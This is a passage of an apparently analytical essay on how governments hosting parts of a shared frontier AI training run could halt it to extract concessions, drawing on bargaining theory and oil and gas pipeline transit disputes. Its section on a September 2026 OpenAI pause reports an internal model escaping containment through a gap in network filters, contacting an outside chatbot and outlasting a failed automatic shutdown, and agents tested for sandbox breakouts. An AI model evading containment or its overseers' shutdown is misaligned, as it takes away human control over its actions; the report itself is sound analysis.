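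This favours the Shapley value, though not by a wide margin. The test covers only two countries, and Ukraine's estimated share ranges from under 14% to almost 27% under other assumptions about Russia's costs and gas prices. The predicted share also varies, from 12% to 22%, across the delays of two to six years and discount rates of 5% to 15% that Hubert and Ikonnikova considered reasonable. That makes the fit at 16.8% less impressive. The evidence does support their broader finding that Ukraine got less than it could have demanded if new pipelines were impossible, and more than it could have demanded if they could be built instantly.

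The core may still help gauge how long a deal will last. Ukraine's and Belarus's actual shares were mostly near or above the maximum the core allows, and Hubert and Ikonnikova suggest that this is why the countries kept reopening their agreements. A sponsor that pays a host its full Shapley share has a continuing reason to look for a way to bypass that host.

The benefit of a bypass also depends on who controls it. When Hubert and Ikonnikova added one new pipeline at a time to the existing network, a bypass through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia cut Ukraine's share from 32% to 23.5%. Russia gained only 2 points, because those three countries took most of the difference. The Baltic pipeline, which crossed none of them, cost far more to build but raised Russia's share from 57% to 80%. Hubert and Cobanli (2012), in *Pipeline Power*, extended the model to more of Europe and found the same large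 benefit from the Baltic route. They also found that, once it was built, a further pipeline under the Black Sea would have added too little bargaining power to justify its cost. For the sponsor of a shared run, the equivalent of the Baltic route is a cluster on its own soil, because a government hosting replacement machines elsewhere could also ask for a share.

### How quickly could the sponsor replace a host?

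Applied to a shared run, the gas model implies that the time needed to bring up replacement capacity determines how much a host can extract. The model's weight α carries over directly. If the sponsor can replace a lone host after τ years, and the result loses value at a yearly rate r in the meantime, the sponsor still gets a fraction α of the value without that host. The two sides bargain only over the remaining 1 − α, so an even split gives the host (1 − α)/2 of the value.

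A pipeline earns money for decades, so a discount rate of 10% is reasonable. A frontier model can lose value much faster, because competitors may soon have an equally good one. The second column of figures below assumes that the model's value halves with each year of delay (r = 100%).

| Time to replace the host | Host's share if r = 10% | Host's share if r = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | 8% |
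| 1 year | 5% | 25% |
| 2 years | 9% | 38% |

The two-year row applies if the sponsor has to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that an AI data centre takes an average of about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, before any delays from the war in Iran. Most of the other countries studied needed two to three years. A sponsor that starts building only after a host has halted the run is therefore much too late. Renting is faster, because a cloud company with enough compatible chips might free them in weeks or months. But it would charge a hurried sponsor more, and the project's members may have agreed not to train large models on outside machines.

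If a host halts its site, the quickest replacement is the project's machines at other sites. How well they can take over depends on how the engineers have divided the work. In the tightest arrangement, every site holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After each small step, the sites combine their results, and none can begin the next step until it has everyone's. If one site drops out, the others wait until the engineers remove it from the schedule. Training then continues, and the main effect is slower progress.

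Slow links between countries make that arrangement inefficient, so much of the recent research on distributed training uses looser ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a summary of its changes with the others. If a site drops out, its training since the last exchange is lost, but the others may hardly need to pause. They then process less data in each round, which can also change how well the model learns, so engineers may have to adjust the training settings.

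A third approach gives each site a different part of the model. Losing a site is then more serious, because no other site can do its part of the calculation. The run stops until engineers load the missing part from a checkpoint onto other machines. If the remaining chips don't have enough memory for it, the run can't resume until the project gets more chips. A project that expected trouble from its hosts would avoid this approach or keep copies of every part elsewhere.

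These measures help only against a host that withdraws its own site. Good engineering can bring m below n in the formula when the machines are the only obstacle, but a switch that stops the whole run, or a rule that every state must sign, raises m back to n however the machines are linked.

### What a week's halt costs

Most halts would be temporary, and a host that can sustain one for only ten weeks can't bargain over the whole value of the run. A rough weekly figure better shows what is at stake. The calculation here assumes a 1-gigawatt cluster, a fifth of the size Belfield projected for 2030.

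Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the revenue of a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would bring in nearly $2 billion a month, or about $460 million a week. A training cluster does not earn this money while it trains, but the time on its chips would sell for about that much, and a stop-all halt wastes that time.

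They also estimated the cost of opening a data centre late, which is much lower. A three-month delay costs the 100-megawatt site $178 million over its lifetime, or about $0.14 billion a week for a gigawatt. The cost is lower because a late opening mostly postpones revenue rather than destroying it, and the owner usually hasn't bought the chips yet. By the middle of a training run the owner has bought them, and they lose value whether or not they are running. If the chips and servers cost $30 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $0.12 billion a week. That figure is a minimum, and it should not be added to the $0.46 billion, because the price of computing time already has to cover the chips' loss of value.

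Lost time against competitors could easily cost more than idle machines, and it is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose $40 billion of the run's $100 billion value comes from finishing before a rival that is six months behind, and this advantage shrinks evenly to zero over 26 weeks of delay. Each week then adds about $1.5 billion to the cost of the delay. If the rival is only three months behind, each week adds about $3.1 billion, and if there is no serious rival, the only cost is from idle machines.

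| Cost of one week's halt | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chips going out of date | $30 billion of equipment, five-year life | $0.12 billion |
| Computing time wasted (includes the line above) | 1 gigawatt at $2 billion a month | $0.46 billion |
| Lead lost to a rival | $40 billion advantage, six-month lead | $1.5 billion |
| Total, with a rival | Second and third lines | About $2 billion |

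With a rival in the race, a ten-week halt would cost the sponsor $20 billion, at $2 billion a week. If the two sides split that loss evenly, the host would get $10 billion for calling off the halt, much less than the $35 billion Norland could get by threatening to refuse forever. Without a rival, the same halt would cost $1.2 billion to $4.6 billion. So how much the sponsor could lose depends at least as much on the state of the race as on anything in the project's design, and a competitor's announcement could multiply a host's bargaining power.

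For comparison, suppose a host with 6.25% of the chips withdraws only its own site when ten weeks of training remain. The run takes about five days longer, which costs about $1.3 billion in lost lead and extra computing time, not counting the time engineers need to reorganise the work. With a stop-all switch, the same host could threaten a loss fifteen times as large over the same ten weeks.

### A real halt: OpenAI in September 2026

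OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026 and resumed it on 1 October. The episode shows what an interruption of frontier training involves, but it can't show how a host would bargain, because no government ordered the pause and the company controlled all the machines.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), on 20 September an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. An alert went off within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*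 (2026) describes how, during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before training resumed.

The pause lasted about six days, which at the rate worked out above would cost a 1-gigawatt project about $1.7 billion, though OpenAI's own loss may have been quite different. OpenAI evidently thought it could afford the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted it as the company's second halt in three months, and the company said it expected to pause again. Developers who plan for interruptions of a week or two will not pay much to avoid one, so a host would need to threaten a halt of months to extract much.

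But the model that caused the trouble never went back into training. TechSpot reports that OpenAI decided to start a new run with better alignment instead. Checkpoints therefore protect a sponsor less well, since they preserve the work only if people still trust the saved model. If the sponsor of the 1-gigawatt run had to start again after thirty weeks of training, it would waste about $14 billion of computing time and lose its whole six-month lead, worth another $40 billion. A host that persuaded the other members that a model was dangerous, whether or not it believed this itself, could therefore do far more damage than it could by only halting the run.

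### When every host charges a toll

The Shapley value and the core both assume that the parties reach an agreement and the run goes ahead, and differ only in how they divide its value. But if several hosts set their prices separately, the prices may add up to more than the run is worth.

Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, analysed this problem with the example of a car park. One person sells green permits and another sells red ones, and a driver needs both to get in. Each seller sets a price independently. When one raises the price, some drivers stay away, and the other seller loses their money too. Neither considers the other's loss, so both charge too much and the car park is at least half empty. Economists call this an anticommons, the reverse of a common pasture that everybody overuses because nobody can keep the others out.

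Suppose that demand is linear, so that the number of users is Q = (a − P)/b when the total price is P. Here a is the price at which nobody comes, and a/b is the number who would come if entry were free. With n sellers, each one picks the price p that maximises its own revenue, pQ. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = a − P for every seller. All of them therefore charge the same price and P = np, so p = a/(n + 1). Putting this back into the demand equation gives

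Q = (a/b)/(n + 1).

With n sellers, use falls to 1/(n + 1) of what it would be if entry were free. One seller cuts it to a half, four to a fifth, and eight to a ninth.

For a shared project, "use" could mean the number of training runs that go ahead. Suppose the project considers many runs, whose values after costs are spread evenly between zero and $100 billion, and every run needs a signature from each host before it starts. The hosts set their fees without knowing which run is coming. A single host would charge $50 billion, and half of the runs would still be worth doing. Four hosts would charge $20 billion each, so only the fifth of runs worth more than $80 billion would go ahead. The four hosts would also earn less in total, averaging $16 billion between them for each possible run, compared with $25 billion for the single host.

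These exact fractions depend on the straight-line demand, and the whole result depends on the hosts failing to make a deal. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that everyone could gain from a deal, and that the people with a right to exclude others tend to be few. Eight governments with seats on the same board could quickly agree on a joint fee. If they also knew what a particular run was worth, they could divide the gain and let the run proceed, and the Shapley value would apply again.

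Hosts might not charge openly stated fees, however. One might want a tariff lifted, another a military base and a third a larger share of the chips, and each might ask in private because asking in public would be embarrassing. None would then know how much the others were asking for, so hosts that extort in secret are the most likely to demand more in total than the run is worth and end it by accident.

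## When would a threat to halt be believed?

Norland can collect $10 billion for calling off a ten-week halt only if the sponsor believes that the run would otherwise stay stopped. But a halt would also lose Norland hosting income and some of the value of any stake it owns, and the other members might punish it. A sponsor that takes this into account may conclude that Norland is bluffing.

### What a halt costs the host

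Suppose that a host owns a share s of the project, and that each week of delay costs the project L. The host also loses h in hosting income and r through retaliation and damage to its reputation. If a week's delay is worth b to the host, for example because its own AI programme catches up, then halting pays for its own sake only if

b > sL + h + r.

The table applies this to three kinds of host. It uses the estimate of $2 billion a week for L and sets h at $0.1 billion, about what Norland earns from hosting. The figures for b and r are guesses, with r at $0.2 billion.

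| Host | Benefit of delay | Share of the project's loss | Lost income and retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 20% of the project | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Owns nothing, and rents out land and power | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Owns 5% and has a rival national programme | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.8 |

*Billions of dollars for each week of a halt.*

The part-owner would lose $7 billion over ten weeks, so its threats to halt are hard to believe. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on how middle powers could build frontier AI together, proposes limiting how early members can withdraw their money. This would strengthen the deterrent, because a government that left early would lose what it had put in.

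The landlord would lose only $3 billion over the same ten weeks, while the sponsor would lose $20 billion. The landlord might lose less if its contract obliges the sponsor to keep paying rent during a halt. The main restraint on a landlord is the prospect of retaliation, but the other members may not agree to retaliate against a government that says it is worried about safety.

Retaliation also tends to come mostly at the start. Suppose the landlord loses $2 billion in trade and goodwill on the first day and $0.1 billion a week after that. A ten-week halt still costs it $3 billion, so it has the same reason not to start. But once it has started, giving up early saves it only $0.1 billion a week, so the sponsor will find it hard to make the landlord back down.

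### Why an unprofitable threat can work

Workers go on strike even though they lose their wages, and employers often give in to them. So the sponsor may not be able to ignore the part-owner or the landlord, even though the inequality alone implies that it could ignore both.

One explanation is brinkmanship, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that would never choose a disaster can still threaten to make one more likely. A halted run might never restart, because a rival finishes first or the members fall out. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of ending the project for good, which would cost the sponsor $70 billion and Norland $14 billion. Norland would not destroy the project on purpose, but a 10% risk of doing so costs it only $1.4 billion on average, compared with $7 billion for the sponsor. If Norland demands $5 billion, the sponsor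 does better to pay than to take the risk. The gamble is worthwhile for Norland if it thinks the sponsor is at least 31% likely to pay after a halt that the project survives, since 0.9 × 0.31 × $5 billion is about $1.4 billion.

The smaller the demand, the less credible the threat needs to be. A 1% chance of losing $70 billion is enough to justify a payment of $0.7 billion. In Forethought's note, MacAskill discusses threats that allies could use to bring the United States into a joint project, such as refusing to supply chipmaking machines. MacAskill suggests that these might not need to be very believable, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would keep most of the control. The sponsor's best defence is a reputation for never paying, because each payment encourages the other hosts to try. That reputation is expensive to build, since the sponsor must accept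 a halt or two that it could have avoided for a small payment.

Ignorance can also lead to a halt that both sides would rather avoid. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they could agree in advance on whatever settlement the war would produce and avoid the losses. The same question applies to a halt. If it would end after ten weeks with the sponsor paying the landlord $6 billion, the landlord would be $3 billion better off and the sponsor $26 billion worse off. Both would do better with an immediate payment of anything between $3 billion and $26 billion.

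Fearon answers that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. Suppose Norland is a landlord that loses $0.3 billion a week if its government is secure, but $0.5 billion if its coalition is fragile. The sponsor would eventually pay $6 billion to a secure government and only $1 billion to a fragile one. A fragile government will therefore claim to be secure, and the sponsor has no reason to believe it.

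A ten-week halt would show that a government is secure, because only a secure government has a reason to hold out that long. The halt would cost a fragile government $5 billion, cancelling everything it could gain by passing as secure. A secure government would lose $3 billion and still come out ahead.

The sponsor could avoid the halt by offering $3 billion at the start, which even a secure government would accept. But if the government is fragile, that is $2 billion more than necessary. A sponsor that is 95% sure Norland is fragile does better to offer $1 billion. This costs an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 26 = $2.25 billion, with a 5% chance of a ten-week halt. A rational sponsor will therefore sometimes provoke a halt because it thinks the threat is a bluff.

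The sponsor has private information too, because it knows better than Norland how good the model is likely to be. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton 1992) models a buyer and a seller who each know only what the deal is worth to them. Each signals a strong bargaining position by waiting before making an offer, and whoever has more to gain is more impatient and concedes sooner. They always reach a deal if one is worth making, but often only after a delay that reduces what they gain from it. Economists have explained strikes similarly. A very profitable firm settles early, while a struggling one endures the strike to prove that it can't afford higher wages. By the same logic, a sponsor with disappointing test results could wait out a halt, while one with an excellent model would want to settle within days.

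A host could start with a very short halt. Two days would cost a fragile government only about $0.14 billion, so a halt that short would show that the switch works and that ministers dare to use it, but would be weak evidence of how long they would hold out. A host could also copy the unions that keep working under an expired contract while they negotiate. Norland might let the run continue but delay inspections, visas and permits. This would put less pressure on the sponsor, but Norland would lose almost nothing and could deny that it was bargaining.

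Even two governments that knew everything about each other might fail to agree, because neither can bind itself. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Norland can take $3 billion today and ask for more next week. The sponsor can promise a share of future profits and break that promise once the run is over and Norland's switch no longer matters. Fearon uses the same problem to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks because it doesn't trust a rising rival to keep its word later. The last weeks of a run are therefore especially dangerous, because the sponsor has the most to lose and Norland is about to lose its leverage.

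### Hosts that want the delay

The host with a rival programme gains from the halt itself, so it doesn't need the sponsor to believe its threat. Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed the commercial version of stalling in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit by making production more expensive for everyone, itself included, if its competitors suffer more. In an American case from the 1960s, a small coal company accused large mining firms of agreeing with the miners' union on wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large firms used more machinery and less labour, so higher wages would have hurt them less. A host that stalls likewise accepts a loss on the shared run to impose a bigger one on its competitor.

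A rival host is expensive to buy off. The part-owner and the landlord lose money every week of a halt, so they would be better off accepting almost any offer. The rival host gains $0.8 billion a week from a halt, and if it is six months behind, it would want at least 26 × 0.8 = $20.8 billion to let the run continue. The halt would cost the sponsor about $49 billion over the same period, so in theory both would gain from a deal at $30 billion. But money might not compensate a government that expects to fall permanently behind in military or economic power. It would probably ask for the model itself or the methods used to train it, and the sponsor might consider it unsafe to share either.

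MacAskill's proposed ban on outside training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations would remove much of a host's motive to halt. If every member obeyed the ban, no host could use a halt to catch up, and b would be close to zero.

The ban would not bind states outside the project, and they could pay a host to stall. A competitor six months behind might well offer Norland $0.5 billion a week, which would more than cover the $0.3 billion Norland loses as a landlord. Leicht expects the United States to use similar tactics against a middle-power project. It could offer one member large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving, and the sponsor would then be bargaining with a host that already had a better offer.

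Aarne and Petrie describe a worse danger in their flexHEG proposal. One state might secretly find a way to free its own chips from the restrictions, then refuse to sign the regular updates that everyone else's chips need. Those chips would shut down while it carried on alone. That state would lose very little computing power by refusing and would benefit enormously from the delay. Aarne and Petrie worry that other governments might take drastic action to prevent this, and that the mere possibility could deter important states from taking part in the system.

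Their model of why states keep such agreements helps to show what is different here. It gives a state a value of 1 for cooperating, U for winning an AI race, and 0 for losing the race or for a catastrophe. Breaking the agreement first pays only if

U × (1 − c) × w > 1,

where c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the first cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't. With U at 1.5 and c at 10%, cheating pays only if w is above 74%. If the others detect cheating quickly and respond in kind, w stays near 50%, so the agreement holds. But a state that had disabled everyone else's chips might have a 95% chance of winning, which makes the left side 1.28. The same governments that would resist ordinary cheating would then be tempted. Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement which only checks what chips are doing, without being able to block them, would be safer in this respect, because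 the other states could abandon it and resume their own work at once.

### The leading state's own leverage

The United States, like smaller hosts, could extort the other governments. It can restrict the supply of advanced chips, access to the best models, and entry to its market. Three episodes in 2026 show how readily it uses some of these powers, although none involved a shared run.

On 12 June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details, and that the one technique the company had seen revealed only minor software flaws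 that other public models could also find.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then it had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. That promise could be a sensible response to a security problem or a concession made under pressure, and the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Outsiders would have the same trouble telling whether Norland had halted a run for safety or to extract concessions.

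The US government asked its allies for nothing, so the cut-off wasn't extortion. Leicht argues that the government was acting on domestic security concerns and barely considered the effect on other countries. But an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) described the other six members of the G7 as "quite annoyed and upset", and *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that politicians in France and the Netherlands renewed their calls for independent European AI.

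The government restricted access again despite this anger. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them before release, because it wanted to secure American systems first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). By 11 October it had changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so a partner that could wait lost little. But if either had come in the last weeks of a close race, the delay could have done serious harm.

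The third episode was closer to a bargaining threat. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, described a draft letter in which the State Department told 35 countries to choose between the American and Chinese AI camps. Members of the American camp would share in AI investment opportunities, and countries that also joined China's would be shut out.

In a shared run, the United States would lose more from a halt than any other member. With a 52% share of MacAskill's project, it would bear about $1 billion of the $2 billion lost each week. But it could make a better threat, to finish the run without the others. It would have half of the machines on its own territory and could probably get more. The smaller members would lose their share of the model, and some might also lose access to advanced chips. Since the United States could do well even if bargaining failed,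 its threat to walk out would be easier to believe than Norland's threat to stop everything. That could make it the more dangerous extortionist, and removing the smaller hosts' vetoes would leave it less restrained.

The allies' best response is to use their own leverage over the chip supply. Leicht proposes that a group of middle powers respond to any American ban on chip sales by withholding the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. This would also hurt Nvidia, giving it a reason to lobby the US government to back down. Leicht calls the plan a highly risky bet, partly because it would use up leverage that these countries might need for something else.

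### Does mutual dependence deter abuse?

Leicht's plan relies on the old hope that governments which need each other will treat each other better. The inequality supports this only in part, because dependence on the project deters a host from halting it if the host is also dependent, but otherwise mostly increases what the host can demand. If Norland's share of the project rises from 5% to 20%, a week's halt costs it $0.7 billion instead of $0.4 billion, so it has more reason not to halt the run. But if its share stays at 5% and the project's value doubles, raising L to $4 billion, Norland's weekly loss rises only from $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion, while the other members' loss rises from $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion. Norland can then demand far more while risking only a little more itself.

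Many of the ties countries are forming with American AI companies are lopsided in this way. Leicht points out in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that a country which buys a data centre is largely stuck with it, and may then depend on one American developer to supply and maintain the models. If the relationship broke down, the company would lose a customer, but the country could lose services its government and businesses rely on.

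Deterrence also requires leaders to care about the losses. Leicht still sees mutual dependence as the best hope for most countries, but doubts that it can restrain the current US administration, which gives little weight to long-term losses. The events of 2026 support that doubt. They damaged America's reputation, and the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* links the June order to European efforts to rely less on American technology. But Europe would need years to build alternatives, and a president who wants a result this month may disregard losses that are years away.

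Expectations matter as much as the size of the losses. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in the 1990s that trade makes states peaceful only while they expect it to continue. A state that depends on a partner and expects to be cut off has a reason to act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, describes a similar risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, because that state could not convincingly promise to share power afterwards. A small host can use its veto, which is much less violent than war. If American policy leads it to expect that it will lose access to the finished model anyway, it has less to lose by stopping the run while it still can.

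## What happened when transit states could shut a pipeline?

Norland is in much the same position as a country that an oil or gas pipeline crosses on its way to buyers. Transit states have been able to stop the flow since the first Iraqi export pipeline opened in 1934. The energy economist Paul Stevens compared twelve cases in *Cross-Border Oil and Gas Pipelines* (2003), a study for ESMAP, a joint programme of the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme. He traced conflicts over pipelines to three causes: the governments and companies involved want different things, no court has authority over all of them, and they have no agreed way to divide the gains. All three would probably be present in a shared training run.

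### Why a transit state can afford to squeeze

If a pipeline stops, the exporting country loses its income from the field and the importing country loses fuel. A state that only carries the oil loses its transit fee and perhaps some of its reputation. It resembles the landlord in the previous section, which would lose little by halting the run because it owned no part of the project.

The pipeline's owner has the same weakness as the owner of the printing press. Nearly all the cost of a pipeline is construction, and the main running cost is fuel for the pumps. If the owner needs $1 a barrel to pay off the construction and $0.10 a barrel to run the line, a transit state can take almost the whole dollar and the owner will still keep the oil flowing, though nobody will want to build a second pipeline there.

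A transit state can demand more if the oil is valuable and has no other way out. The cost of the next-best route usually limits the demand, because a producer will not pay more to cross a country than to go around it. Syria's demands reached that limit several times.

### Syria's demands

American oil companies owned the Trans-Arabian Pipeline, or Tapline, which carried Saudi oil through Jordan, Syria and Lebanon to the Mediterranean. Syria's president was reluctant to let it cross the country, according to the Washington Institute's *Syria’s Pipeline Dream Meets Hard Realities*. The army chief who overthrew him in March 1949 quickly approved it, and the line opened the following year.

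In May 1970 a bulldozer working on telephone cables broke the Tapline oil pipeline in southern Syria. The Syrian government refused to allow repairs without a new transit agreement. It got one in January 1971, with double the fee and a further $9 million to settle other claims. Syria's government changed during the dispute, but the financial demands stayed the same. This fits the argument in Stevens (2009), a report for the think tank Chatham House, that bad relations between neighbours explain only part of the trouble with transit pipelines and that the terms of payment also matter. Jordan and Lebanon, whose refineries used oil from Tapline, had pressed less hard than Syria.

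Libya also gained from the stoppage, because the shortage in the Mediterranean strengthened its position in negotiations for a higher price for its own oil. In 1971 it gave Syria a large amount of aid. ESMAP found no evidence that the two governments had colluded, but an outside competitor can benefit enough from a halt to pay for one.

Syria's success did not last, because the oil companies could also load tankers in the Persian Gulf, and the higher fees made the pipeline their second choice. When European demand fell, they sent less oil through Tapline and kept the tankers full. Tanker rates collapsed after the oil shock of 1973, and in February 1975 the company announced that it would close the line. From then on it mainly supplied the refineries in Jordan and Lebanon, and in 1983 it abandoned its Syrian and Lebanese assets.

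A second pipeline, owned by a group of Western oil companies called the Iraq Petroleum Company (IPC), brought oil from Kirkuk in northern Iraq to the Syrian coast, with a branch to Lebanon. The IPC's 1931 agreement was to run for 70 years with no transit fee, but Syria obtained better terms in 1955. In 1966 a new Syrian government demanded more, including back payments. When talks failed, it raised the transit fee by 46% and added a surcharge for past underpayment. The IPC stopped pumping. Syria then reported pumping problems that kept oil from reaching Lebanon, and would not let the company investigate.

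Syria gave in after about three months and accepted terms that the IPC had offered earlier. The oil industry had easily replaced the Iraqi supplies. The IPC's owners had a reason to welcome the stoppage, because other governments in the region wanted them to produce more and the owners could blame Syria for cutting output in Iraq. They also feared that back payments to Syria would lead other governments to demand the same. Syria risked losing its fees permanently.

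The same kind of threat worked in January 1973. Iraq had nationalised the IPC, so Syria was now dealing with a government that depended on the revenue, and rising oil prices made each lost barrel more expensive. Syria asked for double the fees and cheap oil for its own use, and threatened to act alone if Iraq refused. Iraq agreed. By 1975 Syria was paying $3.05 a barrel for oil with a market price of $11.85. That discount was worth $88 million a year, on top of $100 million in transit income.

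Iraq then built pipelines that bypassed Syria. It opened one south to the Persian Gulf in December 1975, stopped pumping through Syria three months later, and opened a third route, through Turkey, in January 1977. When oil crossed Syria again in 1979, the fee was slightly lower than the one Iraq paid Turkey.

Syria closed the line again in April 1982, during the war between Iran and Iraq. Iran had promised to supply Syria with 180,000 barrels of oil a day. The Syrian government first blamed a dispute over transit fees and later admitted that its decision was political. This was a form of stalling in which an outsider rewarded the host and the host gave a false reason. A higher fee would probably not have changed Syria's mind, because the deal was meant to weaken Iraq. Apart from a brief revival before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the line has stayed shut.

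Turkey and Saudi Arabia also carried Iraqi oil. In 1981 Turkey asked to raise its transit fee from $0.38 to $1.20, judging that Iraq was desperate. When a second Turkish line opened in 1987, the fee was $0.65. Saudi Arabia was a competing exporter. In February 1987, while it was trying to support the world oil price, it limited Iraq to 250,000 barrels a day, well below what Iraq had expected. A host with its own frontier AI programme would have a similar reason to slow a shared run without stopping it.

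### When the supplier stopped the flow

Russia cut gas supplies first in three disputes of the 2000s. Belarus and Ukraine bought Russian gas for themselves and also carried it to Europe. If Russia withheld their share, they could take gas meant for European customers.

Hubert and Ikonnikova, whose bargaining model was described earlier, recount that a 2002 deal let Belarus buy gas at Russia's domestic price. In return, the Russian gas company Gazprom was to get a controlling stake in Belarus's pipeline company, but the transfer never happened. In early 2004, the two sides could not agree on a new price, and Gazprom stopped supplying Belarus. When Belarus took gas from the export pipeline, Russia shut the whole line, which cut off Poland, Germany and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Russia and Belarus settled before customers in the West ran short.

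In January 2006 Russia cut the flow of gas into Ukraine by the amount Ukraine normally bought. Ukraine took gas from the export pipelines instead. Western importers complained to Russia, which backed down within days to protect its reputation as a reliable supplier.

The dispute resumed in January 2009 over debts, gas prices and transit fees. Russia again cut off Ukraine's own supply, and within a week no gas was crossing Ukraine. Each government blamed the other. The stoppage left parts of the Balkans without heating in midwinter. It ended after two weeks, when Russia and Ukraine signed ten-year contracts for supply and transit.

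Russia's plans for other routes gave it some protection in these disputes. In the late 1990s it had promoted a large pipeline through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia that would have bypassed Ukraine. Hubert and Ikonnikova think the plan helped persuade Ukraine to accept a deal in 2001, and Russia shelved the pipeline soon afterwards. Ukraine also offered to cut its oil tariffs if Russia stopped building a 260-kilometre oil bypass, which opened in 2001. The offer suggests that a bypass can lower a transit state's demands before it carries any oil, provided the transit state believes it will be completed.

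By contrast, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had no serious transit disputes with Russia. Both had sold their sections of the gas pipeline to Western importers, who wanted the gas to arrive.

South Sudan went further than Russia and shut down its own oil production. It had become independent in 2011 with most of the former country's oil, but the only export pipelines ran through Sudan. Sudan asked for about $36 a barrel in fees, and South Sudan offered less than $1. Sudan began taking oil as payment, and in January 2012 South Sudan closed its wells, although oil provided about 98% of its government's revenue. That September, South Sudan agreed to pay roughly $9 to $11 a barrel to process and move the oil, plus $15 a barrel, up to a total of about $3 billion, to compensate Sudan for the income it had lost at independence. Exports did not restart until April 2013, even though both governments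 badly needed the money, so heavy losses on both sides do not guarantee a quick settlement.

### The Druzhba pipeline in 2026

A more recent dispute concerned the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. In late January 2026 a Russian strike hit a pumping station at Brody in western Ukraine, and the flow stopped. Enerdata's *Russian oil transit resumes on Druzhba pipeline, Hungary lifts EUR90bn loan veto* reports that Hungary and Slovakia claimed Ukraine was deliberately keeping the line closed, while Ukraine blamed the Russian attacks.

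Satellite images confirmed that there had been an attack, according to *Oil for a loan* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW. But Ukraine would not let outside observers, including European Union representatives, inspect the damage. OSW believes that Ukraine hoped to end the transit permanently, because the oil sales help pay for Russia's war.

Hungary also had leverage over Ukraine. In February it announced that it would block a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine until the oil returned (Spike, 2026, *Hungary says it will block the EU’s $106 billion loan to Ukraine*). Without the loan, Ukraine risked running short of money as early as June. Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April, but the incoming prime minister, Péter Magyar, also wanted to keep buying the oil. Ukraine restarted the pipeline on 22 April, and EU ambassadors approved the loan the same day.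 In May the line carried about 165,000 barrels a day, its normal level (Money.pl, 2026, *Rosyjska ropa płynie na Węgry i Słowację przez "Przyjaźń".165 tys. baryłek dziennie*).

Outsiders still can't tell how much of the three months went on repairs and how much on bargaining. The timing and the refusal to admit inspectors suggest bargaining, but a country at war also has ordinary reasons to keep foreigners away from a damaged energy site. Norland could similarly defend a closed safety review by saying that an inspection would reveal secrets.

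### Who stopped the flow, and for how long

| Stoppage | Who stopped the flow | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi oil through Syria, 1966–67 | The oil company, after Syria raised its fees | About 3 months |
| Tapline, 1970–71 | A bulldozer, then Syria by refusing repairs | About 8 months |
| Iraqi oil through Syria, 1976–79 | Iraq | Almost 3 years |
| Iraqi oil through Syria, from 1982 | Syria | Many years |
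| Gas through Belarus, 2004 | Russia | Brief |
| Gas through Ukraine, 2009 | Russia at first, then disputed | 2 weeks |
| South Sudan's oil, 2012–13 | South Sudan | About 15 months |
| Druzhba, 2026 | A Russian attack, perhaps prolonged by Ukraine | About 3 months |

Syria's 1982 closure is the only one of these stoppages that a transit state clearly started. In the other cases, the supplier or the pipeline's owner stopped the flow, or something broke and the transit state was slow to allow a restart. The sponsor of a shared run might likewise stop it first, to show a host that it would rather wait than pay. A host could also exploit a halt it did not cause, for example by refusing to let the run restart after a real accident at another site.

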